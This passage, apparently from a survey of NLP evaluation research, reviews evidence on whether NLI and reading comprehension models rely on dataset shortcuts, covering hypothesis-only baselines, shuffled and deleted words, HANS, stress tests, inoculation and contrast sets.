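The way a dataset is made also affects how much the hypothesis alone reveals about the label. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets, and it beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six. The gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, where workers wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label. The classifier did no better than the baseline on three of the five datasets in which people only judged ready-made pairs.

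Besides annotators' habits, world knowledge and grammatical errors can make a label predictable from the hypothesis alone. In a dataset about the roles of participants in events, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result with full input. It had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. In another dataset, built by automatic word replacement, ungrammatical hypotheses tended not to be entailed.

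Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into "easy" examples, which fastText labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" examples, which it did not. Three leading models of the time, trained on full pairs, scored 92–93% on the easy part of SNLI and 69–73% on the hard part. On matched MNLI, they scored 85–88% and 56–64%. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts.

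The gap suggests that the models rely partly on artifacts, but their scores on the hard examples are evidence against their relying only on artifacts. A model that used only the same cues as fastText would get almost every hard example wrong. These models got most of them right, even though none had BERT-style pre-training.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, a later dataset meant to contain fewer such cues. In three rounds of collection, people wrote hypotheses to fool a model. RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone scored 71.3%, 43.3% and 43.0% on the three rounds. When trained and tested without premises, it scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%, which is lower than hypothesis-only models score on SNLI but still above the one-third expected by chance. Adding the premise raised accuracy by less than two points in the second and third rounds, so making the shortcut less effective does not ensure that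 a model learns inference.

### Questions and passages with parts missing

Reading comprehension models can be tested without the question or without the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, retrained existing models on data altered for each test. They removed the question's information by assigning questions to passages at random, and the passage's information by scattering the candidate answers among random words.

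On SQuAD, a network called QANet had an F1 of 79.1 with the full input, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. On other datasets, deleting part of the input lowered scores much less, or not at all. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next one. When the missing word was a verb, one network scored 55.7% without the story and 52.5% with it. In Who-did-What, where the model picks a person's name from an average of 3.5 candidates, another network scored 52.2% without the question and 67.0% with it.

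Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD unusually well designed, but their tests could not detect every shortcut. For example, a model might need the passage but only one word of the question.

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, looked for this kind of shortcut by fine-tuning BERT-base on intact questions from five datasets and then shortening the test questions. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, F1 fell from 73.5 to 61.4 when the model was given only the first half of each question, and to 50.3 when it was given only the first word. Even a simple rule that answered "who" with the first person named in the passage, "when" with the first date, and so on, had an F1 of 35.9.

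On SQuAD 2.0, F1 fell much further, from 75.6 to 36.4 with half the question and to 22.8 with one word. Aksoy and colleagues' failed run showed that a program that never answers gets an F1 of about 50 on this dataset, so BERT's score on one-word questions is poor evidence that one word is enough. Natural Questions also has unanswerable questions, so part of the 50.3 may come from correctly leaving questions unanswered.

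Two other experiments by the same researchers are less informative. Shuffling the sentences of each passage lowered F1 on SQuAD only from 75.6 to 70.5, but the sentence with the answer stayed whole, and a person could usually still find the answer. They also replaced 90% of the answers in SQuAD's training data with random spans. F1 on answerable questions fell from 78.5 to 32.1, and they considered 32.1 suspiciously high. But about 8,700 answerable training questions kept their correct answers, and the random spans contained no competing pattern to learn, so BERT may have learned from the correct answers.

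### Shuffled words

Shuffling the pre-training text barely lowered RoBERTa's score on MNLI, as the previous section described. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) instead trained models on normal MNLI pairs and shuffled the words in the test pairs. They made 100 shuffled versions of each pair, moving every word out of its original position. One hypothesis, "There are boats close to bars and restaurants", became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". RoBERTa-large labelled both versions as entailed by a premise about boats near restaurants.

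The paper's best-known result is that, for 98.7% of MNLI examples, RoBERTa-large correctly labelled at least one shuffled version, although its accuracy on the originals was 90.6%. The 98.7% figure means little by itself, because a program choosing among three labels at random would almost always be right at least once in 100 attempts. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models were confident in their answers, but a confident model can still be right by luck if it gets enough attempts.

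The average over shuffled versions is more useful. When RoBERTa-large labelled an original pair correctly, it also labelled 70.7% of that pair's shuffled versions correctly. For original pairs that it got wrong but sometimes got right after shuffling, the share was 38.3%. These figures imply an accuracy of about 67% on a randomly shuffled pair. A model that ignored word order would give every version the same label, so RoBERTa did use word order, though it was often right without it. InferSent, an older recurrent network, was closer to ignoring order, and kept the correct label on 84.2% of shuffled versions.

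Two experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. RoBERTa got all 200 right because the researchers had chosen only pairs that it labelled correctly when shuffled. On the half that RoBERTa had also labelled correctly in normal order, the better expert scored 65%. People find the task hard, but the selection makes the gap between them and the model look larger than it is.

The effect depends on the dataset. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) reports that shuffling single words lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the first round of ANLI from 73.8% to 35.5%, which is about chance level. When three-word runs stayed together, accuracy was 49.4%.

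### Missing word classes

In the same paper's main experiment, Talman and colleagues tagged each word in MNLI with its part of speech, deleted whole classes of words, such as nouns, and measured BERT-base's accuracy. Its accuracy with intact data was 83.7%.

- With nouns missing only from the test data, accuracy was 69.8%.
- With nouns missing from both training and test data, it was 73.4%.
- With nouns missing only from the training data, it was 80.7%.

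The second result is the clearest evidence about the dataset, since the remaining words predict the label for nearly three quarters of the pairs. Many of the damaged pairs are close to gibberish. For example, BERT correctly chose "neutral" for the premise "The had been found in a in the" and the hypothesis "The that was in the was powdered". Other pairs still contain part of the inference. "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a" look contradictory even without nouns, and a person might well choose the same label.

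The third result is weaker evidence for shortcuts, because the test sentences were intact. BERT could have learned to compare sentences from their remaining words, then applied that skill to nouns it already knew from pre-training. Adding damaged copies to the original training data raised accuracy from 83.7% to 84.1%. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, takes the results on both damaged and intact test sentences as a sign that BERT relies mainly on surface patterns, but the results on damaged sentences support this interpretation better.

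Deleting adverbs from the test data had a surprisingly large effect. It lowered the score by 11.3 points, while deleting determiners such as "the", which were almost twice as common, lowered it by 4.4. A likely reason is that taggers normally class "not" and "never" as adverbs, so deleting adverbs also removed common signs of contradiction.

A year later, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) extended the test to eight GLUE tasks in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* Removing nouns from the test data lowered RoBERTa-base's accuracy from 87.9% to 72.9% on MNLI, but only from 94.6% to 87.3% on SST-2, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A review containing "unclassifiably awful" is still obviously negative without its nouns, so the model could reach this score without relying on a shortcut.

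Models may also guess some of the missing words. RoBERTa correctly guessed the masked first noun in sentences from a paraphrase dataset 14.7% of the time, even with all the other nouns removed. For verbs, it was right 31.1% of the time.

### Large language models: shortcuts or memory

For large language models, memorisation is another possible explanation. Their pre-training text comes from across the web and may include the benchmarks, so a model might recognise a damaged MNLI pair. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* with eight large language models that received written instructions for the task, without fine-tuning. They also repeated the older encoder experiments and came within 0.6 points of the published MNLI scores.

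Because the systems start from different scores, the researchers measured the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

R = 100 × (perturbed score − chance) / (clean score − chance).

"Perturbed" inputs have had words removed or shuffled. R is the percentage of a model's above-chance accuracy that remains on these inputs, so 100 means no loss and 0 means a fall to chance. RoBERTa-base scored 87.8% on intact MNLI pairs and 72.8% on pairs without nouns. MNLI has three labels, so chance is 33.3% and R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or about 72.

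Damaged input also pushed the large models towards a single answer. Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same label to 96% of MNLI pairs when their nouns were deleted. For models whose answer scores were available, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score over all items before picking the highest-scoring label. The correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI without nouns from 22 to 49.

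The table gives R for each system. The last four columns are for new test items. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses for these items, either in MNLI's style or without its known cues.

| System | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New, MNLI style, no nouns | New, no cues, no nouns | New, MNLI style, only nouns and verbs | New, no cues, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
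| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

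With nouns deleted from the input, every system that answers directly kept 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. The fine-tuned encoder and the large models behaved alike, which suggests that the cause lies in the datasets.

Besides having fewer cues, ANLI has questions that depend more on specific facts, which may also contribute to its low values. When the researchers removed only numerals, OLMo 3 32B kept 98% of its above-chance performance on MNLI and 71% on ANLI, although numerals are not among the known MNLI cues.

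Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign that MNLI was more familiar to the models than ANLI, as it should be if memory explained the difference. Qwen3.8-27B guessed masked words correctly about as often in ANLI as in MNLI, once they excluded words that it could copy from the other sentence. They also searched the public pre-training text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the OLMo 3 models, for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found 21% of MNLI's premises but over 70% of those in ANLI's first two rounds, which come from Wikipedia. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared.

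The researchers then compared items whose premises appeared in that text with items whose premises did not. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a difference larger than the 95% margin of error, some in each direction, and about four would be expected to do so by chance. The search could find only exact copies, and the other models' pre-training text was not available, so these checks cannot rule out memorisation in every case.

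To test the shortcut explanation, they trained a hypothesis-only classifier on MNLI and used it to divide the test items into easy and hard, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. Deleting nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's score by 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones, and shuffling words lowered it by 10.2 points less. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes function words including "not", "no" and "never", reversed the pattern. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B behaved the same way, but most of the other models did not. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones after noun deletion.

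The new items give better evidence against memorisation, because none of the models could have seen them. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For 168 items the two language models followed MNLI's instructions, and for 148 they had to avoid known cues such as negation in contradictions. Another 52 pairs came from revisions of Wikipedia articles, for a total of 368. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept those where the volunteers agreed with the intended label.

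With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the items without cues. With only nouns and verbs left, the order reversed in all seven models tested. Memorization does not easily explain this result, and the reversal suggests that the advantage comes from function words. The size of the effect is less certain because most items had only one human label, the cue-free hypotheses were longer, and the gap with nouns removed was only four points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All the models were also tested on the same small set, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

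A model can also keep its score because it has already learned the answer. On BioASQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about biomedical texts, five of the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the texts. The wording of the questions gave no useful cues, so the models most likely relied on biomedical knowledge.

Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasons before it answers, was the exception to the contrast between MNLI and ANLI. Without nouns, it kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. With only one reasoning model and 400 items per task, it is too early to attribute the difference to reasoning. On the new items, it too did better with MNLI's stylistic cues than without them.

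### Whether models use the shortcuts on intact input

A classifier that never sees the premise can use only cues in the hypothesis. A model trained on the whole pair can use those cues or the relation between premise and hypothesis, and two models with the same accuracy may differ in which they use. Hypothesis-only scores and tests on sentences with deleted or shuffled words therefore cannot show which method a model uses on an intact pair.

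Srikanth and Rudinger tested this more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They took examples that a partial-input model labelled correctly and edited the premise or other context so that the correct label changed but the hypothesis still strongly suggested the old one. RoBERTa-base, trained on full examples, often followed the new context despite the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that training on data with artifacts does not stop a model from learning to use the premise.

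*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied the same idea to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn from examples in their prompts. It found that some models rely on partial input, depending on the task and data. The two results are compatible because the first study covered only one model and two datasets.

A model can also learn to pass the shuffling test without becoming noticeably better at inference. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs. The share of MNLI examples with at least one correctly labelled shuffled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on intact pairs rose only from 90.5% to 90.8%. Scores on ANLI also hardly changed, rising slightly in one round and falling slightly in the other two.

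All eight large models scored between 93% and 98% on the new items from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis that lack the known cues but keep the sentences whole. These scores were only one to five points below their scores on the MNLI-style items. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.9% on the cue-free items, so the models must have obtained most of their accuracy by using the premise. However, these items were easier than MNLI, and the study did not test the fine-tuned encoders on them.

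## Test sets built to defeat a suspected shortcut

Researchers can test a suspected shortcut by building a challenge set of intact sentences on which the shortcut gives wrong answers but people can still find the right ones. Using intact sentences avoids a problem with deleting or shuffling words, which produces inputs that nobody would write and that a model may treat differently from ordinary sentences. A model that relies on the shortcut should score far below chance on a challenge set, while one that simply cannot handle unfamiliar examples should score near chance.

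### How HANS works

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS, a challenge set for models trained on MNLI, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that these models judge entailment by the words and phrases the two sentences share, and described three versions of this shortcut, which they call heuristics.

- The lexical overlap heuristic treats a premise as entailing any hypothesis made from its words. It wrongly accepts "The doctor paid the actor" after "The doctor was paid by the actor".
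- The subsequence heuristic treats a premise as entailing any unbroken run of its words. It wrongly accepts "The actor danced" after "The doctor near the actor danced".
- The constituent heuristic treats a premise as entailing any complete phrase or clause within it. It wrongly accepts "The artist slept" after "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

A constituent is always a subsequence, and a subsequence always consists of words from the premise. To keep the three tests separate, McCoy and colleagues excluded an example from a test if it also fell under a narrower heuristic.

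Each heuristic has five sentence templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. A program generated 1,000 examples from each of the 30 templates by filling in nouns and verbs, for a total of 30,000.

A model might reject "The book read the student" simply because books can't read, so McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction the template needs. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly have learned this if "believed" only took a noun as its object in the training data.

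HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear in these examples. Given a premise in which the judge helped the actor, the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, because the actor may also have helped the judge. It could also be a contradiction, because the premise suggests that the help went only one way. The models still choose among three labels, and both neutral and contradiction count as non-entailment. Always answering "entailment" gives an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

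### Near-perfect and near-zero scores

McCoy and colleagues' BERT-base scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it scored 95–99% on examples where the heuristics give the right answer. On examples where they give the wrong answer, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, while the recurrent network ESIM scored 1–2%.

BERT's averages hide large differences between templates. Its accuracy was 39% on conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% when the subject and object swapped places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". For conditionals such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it recognised about half the time that the sentence does not entail "The doctor resigned", but it never recognised that the sentence does not entail "The lawyer danced".

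HANS is also harder than MNLI for people. Ninety-five crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, while Nangia and Bowman measured human accuracy of 92% on MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed examples (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models' errors were almost all on non-entailed examples.

### Whether the data or the model is at fault

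Training on MNLI does little to discourage the heuristics. Its training set has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so answering "entailment" is right in 89% of these cases. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic. Even the 261 contradicting examples are weak evidence against the lexical overlap heuristic, because 133 of them have a negation only in the premise, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model can handle those with a separate rule about negation.

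However, these 2,419 examples make up only 0.6% of the training set, so the heuristic in its strict form can explain very little of a model's MNLI score. A looser association between shared words and entailment could affect many more pairs.

McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the training data. They point to earlier evidence that BERT can match verbs to their subjects, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. BERT probably encoded the grammatical information needed to reject a subject-object swap, but fine-tuning on MNLI did not train it to use that information for inference.

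Accuracy also depends on the model. SPINN, a network that receives each sentence's grammatical structure as part of its input, scored 6% on subsequences and 11% on constituents after training on the same data as ESIM. Model size has a larger effect. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large on MNLI. Averaged over the three heuristics, accuracy on non-entailed examples was 23% for the base model and 53% for the large one.

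BERT-large got 99% of the subject-object swaps right but none of the examples whose premise joined two clauses with "or", such as "The actor helped the lawyers, or the managers stopped the author", which entails neither clause. Chien and Kalita's BERT-base scored 73% on the swaps, where McCoy and colleagues' BERT-base scored 0%. Scores on HANS vary widely between training runs, so a single score of 0% is not a reliable measure of what an architecture can learn.

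### Retraining on similar examples

If gaps in the training data cause the failures, adding the missing kinds of example should help. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new examples from the same 30 templates and added them to MNLI's training set, making it about 8% larger. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. A network that ignores word order still scored only 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples.

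BERT might have memorised the templates. To check this, the researchers retrained it five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing on those six. The table shows some of BERT's results.

| Template left out of training | Correct label | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
| Relative clause on the subject | Non-entailment | 1 | 93 |
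| Clauses joined by "or" | Non-entailment | 1 | 44 |
| Passive premise, roles reversed | Non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
| Passive premise, roles kept | Entailment | 100 | 0 |

BERT had learned something more general than the templates, since it could now reject swaps without having trained on any. But it also seems to have learned a new shortcut, giving one answer for all passive premises instead of identifying who did what to whom. When all the added passives were entailed, it accepted the non-entailed ones, and when all of them were non-entailed, it rejected the entailed ones.

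McCoy and colleagues also tested the retrained BERT on another group's comparative sentences, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". On non-entailed pairs, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. They suggest that short sentences benefited more because most HANS sentences are short.

### Stress tests

Researchers can also choose their targets by studying a model's mistakes. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined 100 MNLI pairs that a leading recurrent network had misclassified. They attributed 29% of the errors to the amount of word overlap and 13% to negation words, and found no clear cause for 26%. They then wrote programs to produce six "stress tests".

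Three of the tests add a statement that is always true, which leaves the logical relation between the two sentences unchanged. The word overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers the share of words the sentences have in common. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, and the length test adds "and true is true" five times to the premise. The spelling test puts one typing error in the hypothesis. The antonym test replaces a word with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". The last test requires reasoning about numbers.

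*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) reports results on these tests for the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pre-trained transformer. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of a recurrent network (BiLSTM) without such pre-training.

| Test, accuracy in % | BiLSTM | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
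|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched, unaltered | 70.2 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Word overlap | 57.0 | 61.2 | 71.0 | 64.3 |
| Negation | 51.4 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 59.0 |
| Length | 49.7 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| Spelling | 65.0 | 79.5 | 83.5 | 85.3 |
| Antonyms | 13.2 | 64.6 | 74.7 | 63.9 |
| Numbers | 31.3 | 56.8 | 63.9 | 64.9 |

The transformers were much more robust than the BiLSTM on length and antonyms, and a typing error lowered their accuracy by only 5–7 points. But adding a few empty words to the hypothesis lowered it by 18–31 points.

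These losses show a real weakness, but the suspected shortcuts explain them poorly and are probably not the cause. A model that associated negation with contradiction should have labelled too many pairs as contradictions. Instead, BERT and XLNet mostly mislabelled entailed pairs as neutral, and RoBERTa mostly mislabelled neutral pairs as entailed. On the word overlap test, XLNet's accuracy fell sharply when Aspillaga and colleagues added one "and true is true" but recovered almost completely as they added more copies. If reduced overlap were the cause, more copies should have lowered accuracy further.

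### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A few hundred examples may be enough to find out why a model failed, although retraining on tens of thousands shows what it can learn. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) fine-tuned models already trained on the original data on a small number of challenge examples, then retested them on both datasets. They distinguish three outcomes.

- If the model now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked examples of this kind.
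- If neither score changes much, the model itself probably cannot handle such examples.
- If the score on the original data falls, the two datasets conflict in some way. One may have a different mix of labels or artifacts of its own.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to ESIM and a simpler network. On the word overlap and negation tests, extra training on 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap between ESIM's original and challenge scores, with little loss of accuracy on MNLI. This suggests that the failures came from gaps in the original training data. Extra training closed little of the gap on the spelling and length tests, which suggests a weakness in the model itself, although ESIM's gap on length was only 2.5 points to begin with.

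The number test gave the third outcome. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but its MNLI accuracy fell substantially. It is unlikely to have learned to reason about quantities from so few examples. The test had its own shortcut, and Liu and colleagues got more than 80% right with three simple rules. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral.

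The result was similar on Adversarial SQuAD, in which every passage ends with an added distracting sentence. Fine-tuning the reading comprehension network BiDAF on 400 examples closed over 60% of the gap but lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD. The network had probably learned to ignore the last sentence, which would help only when that sentence was a distraction.

Inoculation cannot show much when most examples in a challenge set have the same label. Every example in the antonym test is a contradiction, so a model could pass by learning to always give that answer. Liu and colleagues also tested only networks older than BERT. By their criteria, McCoy and colleagues' retrained BERT would clearly fit the first outcome, but it scored 0% on withheld passives, which shows that a model can close the gap without learning the general rule.

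### Changing a single word

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) tests knowledge of word meanings. Each hypothesis is a premise from SNLI's training set with one word or short phrase replaced. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which contradicts the premise if both sentences describe the same scene. Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data, and crowd workers checked the 8,193 resulting pairs.

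ESIM trained on SNLI scored 87.9% on SNLI's test set but 65.6% on the new pairs, although Glockner and colleagues reported that humans were more accurate on the new pairs (94.1%) than on SNLI. ESIM's accuracy was 40.2% for word pairs that never occurred together in a training contradiction and 98.5% for those that did so at least 100 times. It had learned many individual contrasts, such as red and blue, but not that Mars and Venus are different planets.

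Pre-training appears to supply much of this knowledge. Chien and Kalita fine-tuned BERT on MNLI rather than SNLI, yet BERT-base scored 92.2% and BERT-large 94.2%, close to the human estimate. But contradictions make up 87% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would beat ESIM by more than 20 points and trail BERT-base by only five. The gain from ESIM to BERT is still notable, because the two sentences in each pair are nearly identical and a model relying on word overlap would answer "entailment".

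### Contrast sets

Programs can produce thousands of examples, but they make only a few kinds of change. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead had experts edit existing test examples by hand. The edits are small but usually change the correct answer, so cues in the original wording become misleading, as in Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment. The experts did not choose edits based on whether a model failed on them.

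One passage describes a man as a dissolute alcoholic, and a question asks how often he drinks. "Every other night" is a likely answer. An editor changed the description to say that he keeps very healthy habits, which made that answer unlikely. In DROP, a dataset of questions that often require counting or arithmetic, editors changed "shortest" to "longest" or altered the order of events.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. Several of the datasets test reading comprehension, but none is an NLI dataset. They measured average scores and also consistency, which is the share of contrast sets in which a model answers the original example and all its edited versions correctly. The table gives results for fine-tuned systems built on pre-trained models.

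| Dataset and model | Original score | Score after edits | Consistency, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, RoBERTa (accuracy) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP, MTMSN (F1) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref, XLNet (F1) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES, RoBERTa (exact match) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |

The edits did not make the questions much harder for people. Researchers who had not written the edits scored 95.2 on the original Quoref questions and 88.4 on the edited ones, a drop of 6.8 points, while XLNet's score dropped by 15.1. On ROPES, the researchers' score dropped by 3.0 points and RoBERTa's by 15.2.

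Consistency has to be interpreted carefully because it falls as a set gets larger. BoolQ has almost five edited versions per original. If RoBERTa's errors had been independent, it would have answered roughly 17% of these sets entirely correctly, but it actually did so for 59%, because its errors were concentrated in some of the sets.

### Objections to challenge sets

Templates produce sentences that people rarely write, such as "The lawyer by the actor ran". Chien and Kalita consider the stress tests even more artificial. Naik and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with the intended label for 91% of word overlap examples and 85% of length examples, similar to agreement on MNLI. This shows that people can still judge the sentences, but not that a deployed model would often encounter them. Artificiality is less of a concern for subject-object swaps, which use ordinary sentences,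 and for contrast sets, which start from real test examples.

A test set aimed at one shortcut also reveals little about others. The same BERT-large that scored 94% on single-word changes scored 53% on non-entailed HANS examples. Within HANS, it scored 99% on swaps and 0% on "or". Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can reveal failures but cannot confirm that a model has the intended ability. HANS has the same limit, since a high score rules out only heavy reliance on three heuristics.

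The labels may also be open to dispute. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) reports that DeBERTa-v3-large got all 188 pairs in a new test wrong and RoBERTa-large got 183 wrong. The test relies on the idea that "caused the car to stop" suggests a more unusual method than "stopped the car". Every pair is labeled entailment or contradiction, but the models almost always answered "neutral". That answer is defensible, because neither wording logically settles how the car stopped.

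### Newer scores on HANS

Larger language models still show the imbalance after fine-tuning. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI examples. The table compares these models with earlier encoders and with people. Its entailed and non-entailed columns show results averaged over the three heuristics.

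| System | Entailed, % | Non-entailed, % | All of HANS, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, McCoy and colleagues | 97 | 12 | 55 |
| BERT-base, Chien and Kalita | 99 | 23 | 61 |
| BERT-large, Chien and Kalita | 96 | 53 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 39.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 99.2 | 45.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | – | – | 82 |
| Crowd workers | 75 | 77 | 76 |
| Linguists | – | – | 97 |

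The Llama and Qwen results are harder to explain by MNLI's lack of counterexamples because the training set was small. A random sample of 1,000 MNLI pairs would contain only about five that support the strict overlap heuristic. The models may have learned a looser association from the other pairs, or acquired a tendency to answer "entailment" during pre-training.

Gao and colleagues also tried to teach the models explicitly to avoid the heuristics. Their training objective was

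loss = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋),

where L₀ is the usual loss on an example, L₊ is the loss when an instruction to use the full meaning precedes it, and L₋ is the loss when an instruction to rely on word overlap precedes it. The weights λ and γ set the strength of the two added terms. Lowering this loss makes the correct answer more likely after the good instruction and less likely after the bad one. Accuracy on non-entailed examples rose to 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen, so even a direct description of the shortcut removed only part of the problem.

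Prompting a stronger model without fine-tuning worked better. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS with no examples in its prompt, while ten fine-tuned copies of BERT-base averaged 52%. GPT-4o's score is above the crowd workers' average but well below the linguists'. HANS has been public since 2019, so GPT-4o may have seen some of it in pre-training. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may score higher.

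A higher score on HANS can also come from a different bias. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning along with the text. Its HANS accuracy rose to 87%, but its MNLI accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording, which made the model answer "non-entailment" more often. That helped on HANS, where small differences often matter, and hurt on MNLI, where many sentences mean nearly the same thing despite different wording.

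## Experiments that change the fine-tuning data, length or random seed

Pre-trained models fine-tuned on the same MNLI pairs get very different scores on HANS, the challenge set for word-overlap heuristics. The higher-scoring models may have learned more during pre-training, learned more from the few MNLI pairs that contradict the heuristics, or scored higher because of chance variation between training runs. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have removed and added training examples, fine-tuned for longer, and repeated the same training with different random seeds.

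### Learning from a few counterexamples

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version with the best score on ordinary development data. They also studied the task of deciding whether two questions from the website Quora are paraphrases. PAWS, the challenge set for that task, contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The table gives average accuracy; ESIM's scores come from earlier papers.

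| Model | MNLI | HANS | Quora pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base from scratch | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, the two models without a pre-trained encoder score at chance. Accuracy on HANS rises with model size and with the amount of pre-training text. RoBERTa-base beats BERT-base by 2.9 points on MNLI but by 11.6 on HANS.

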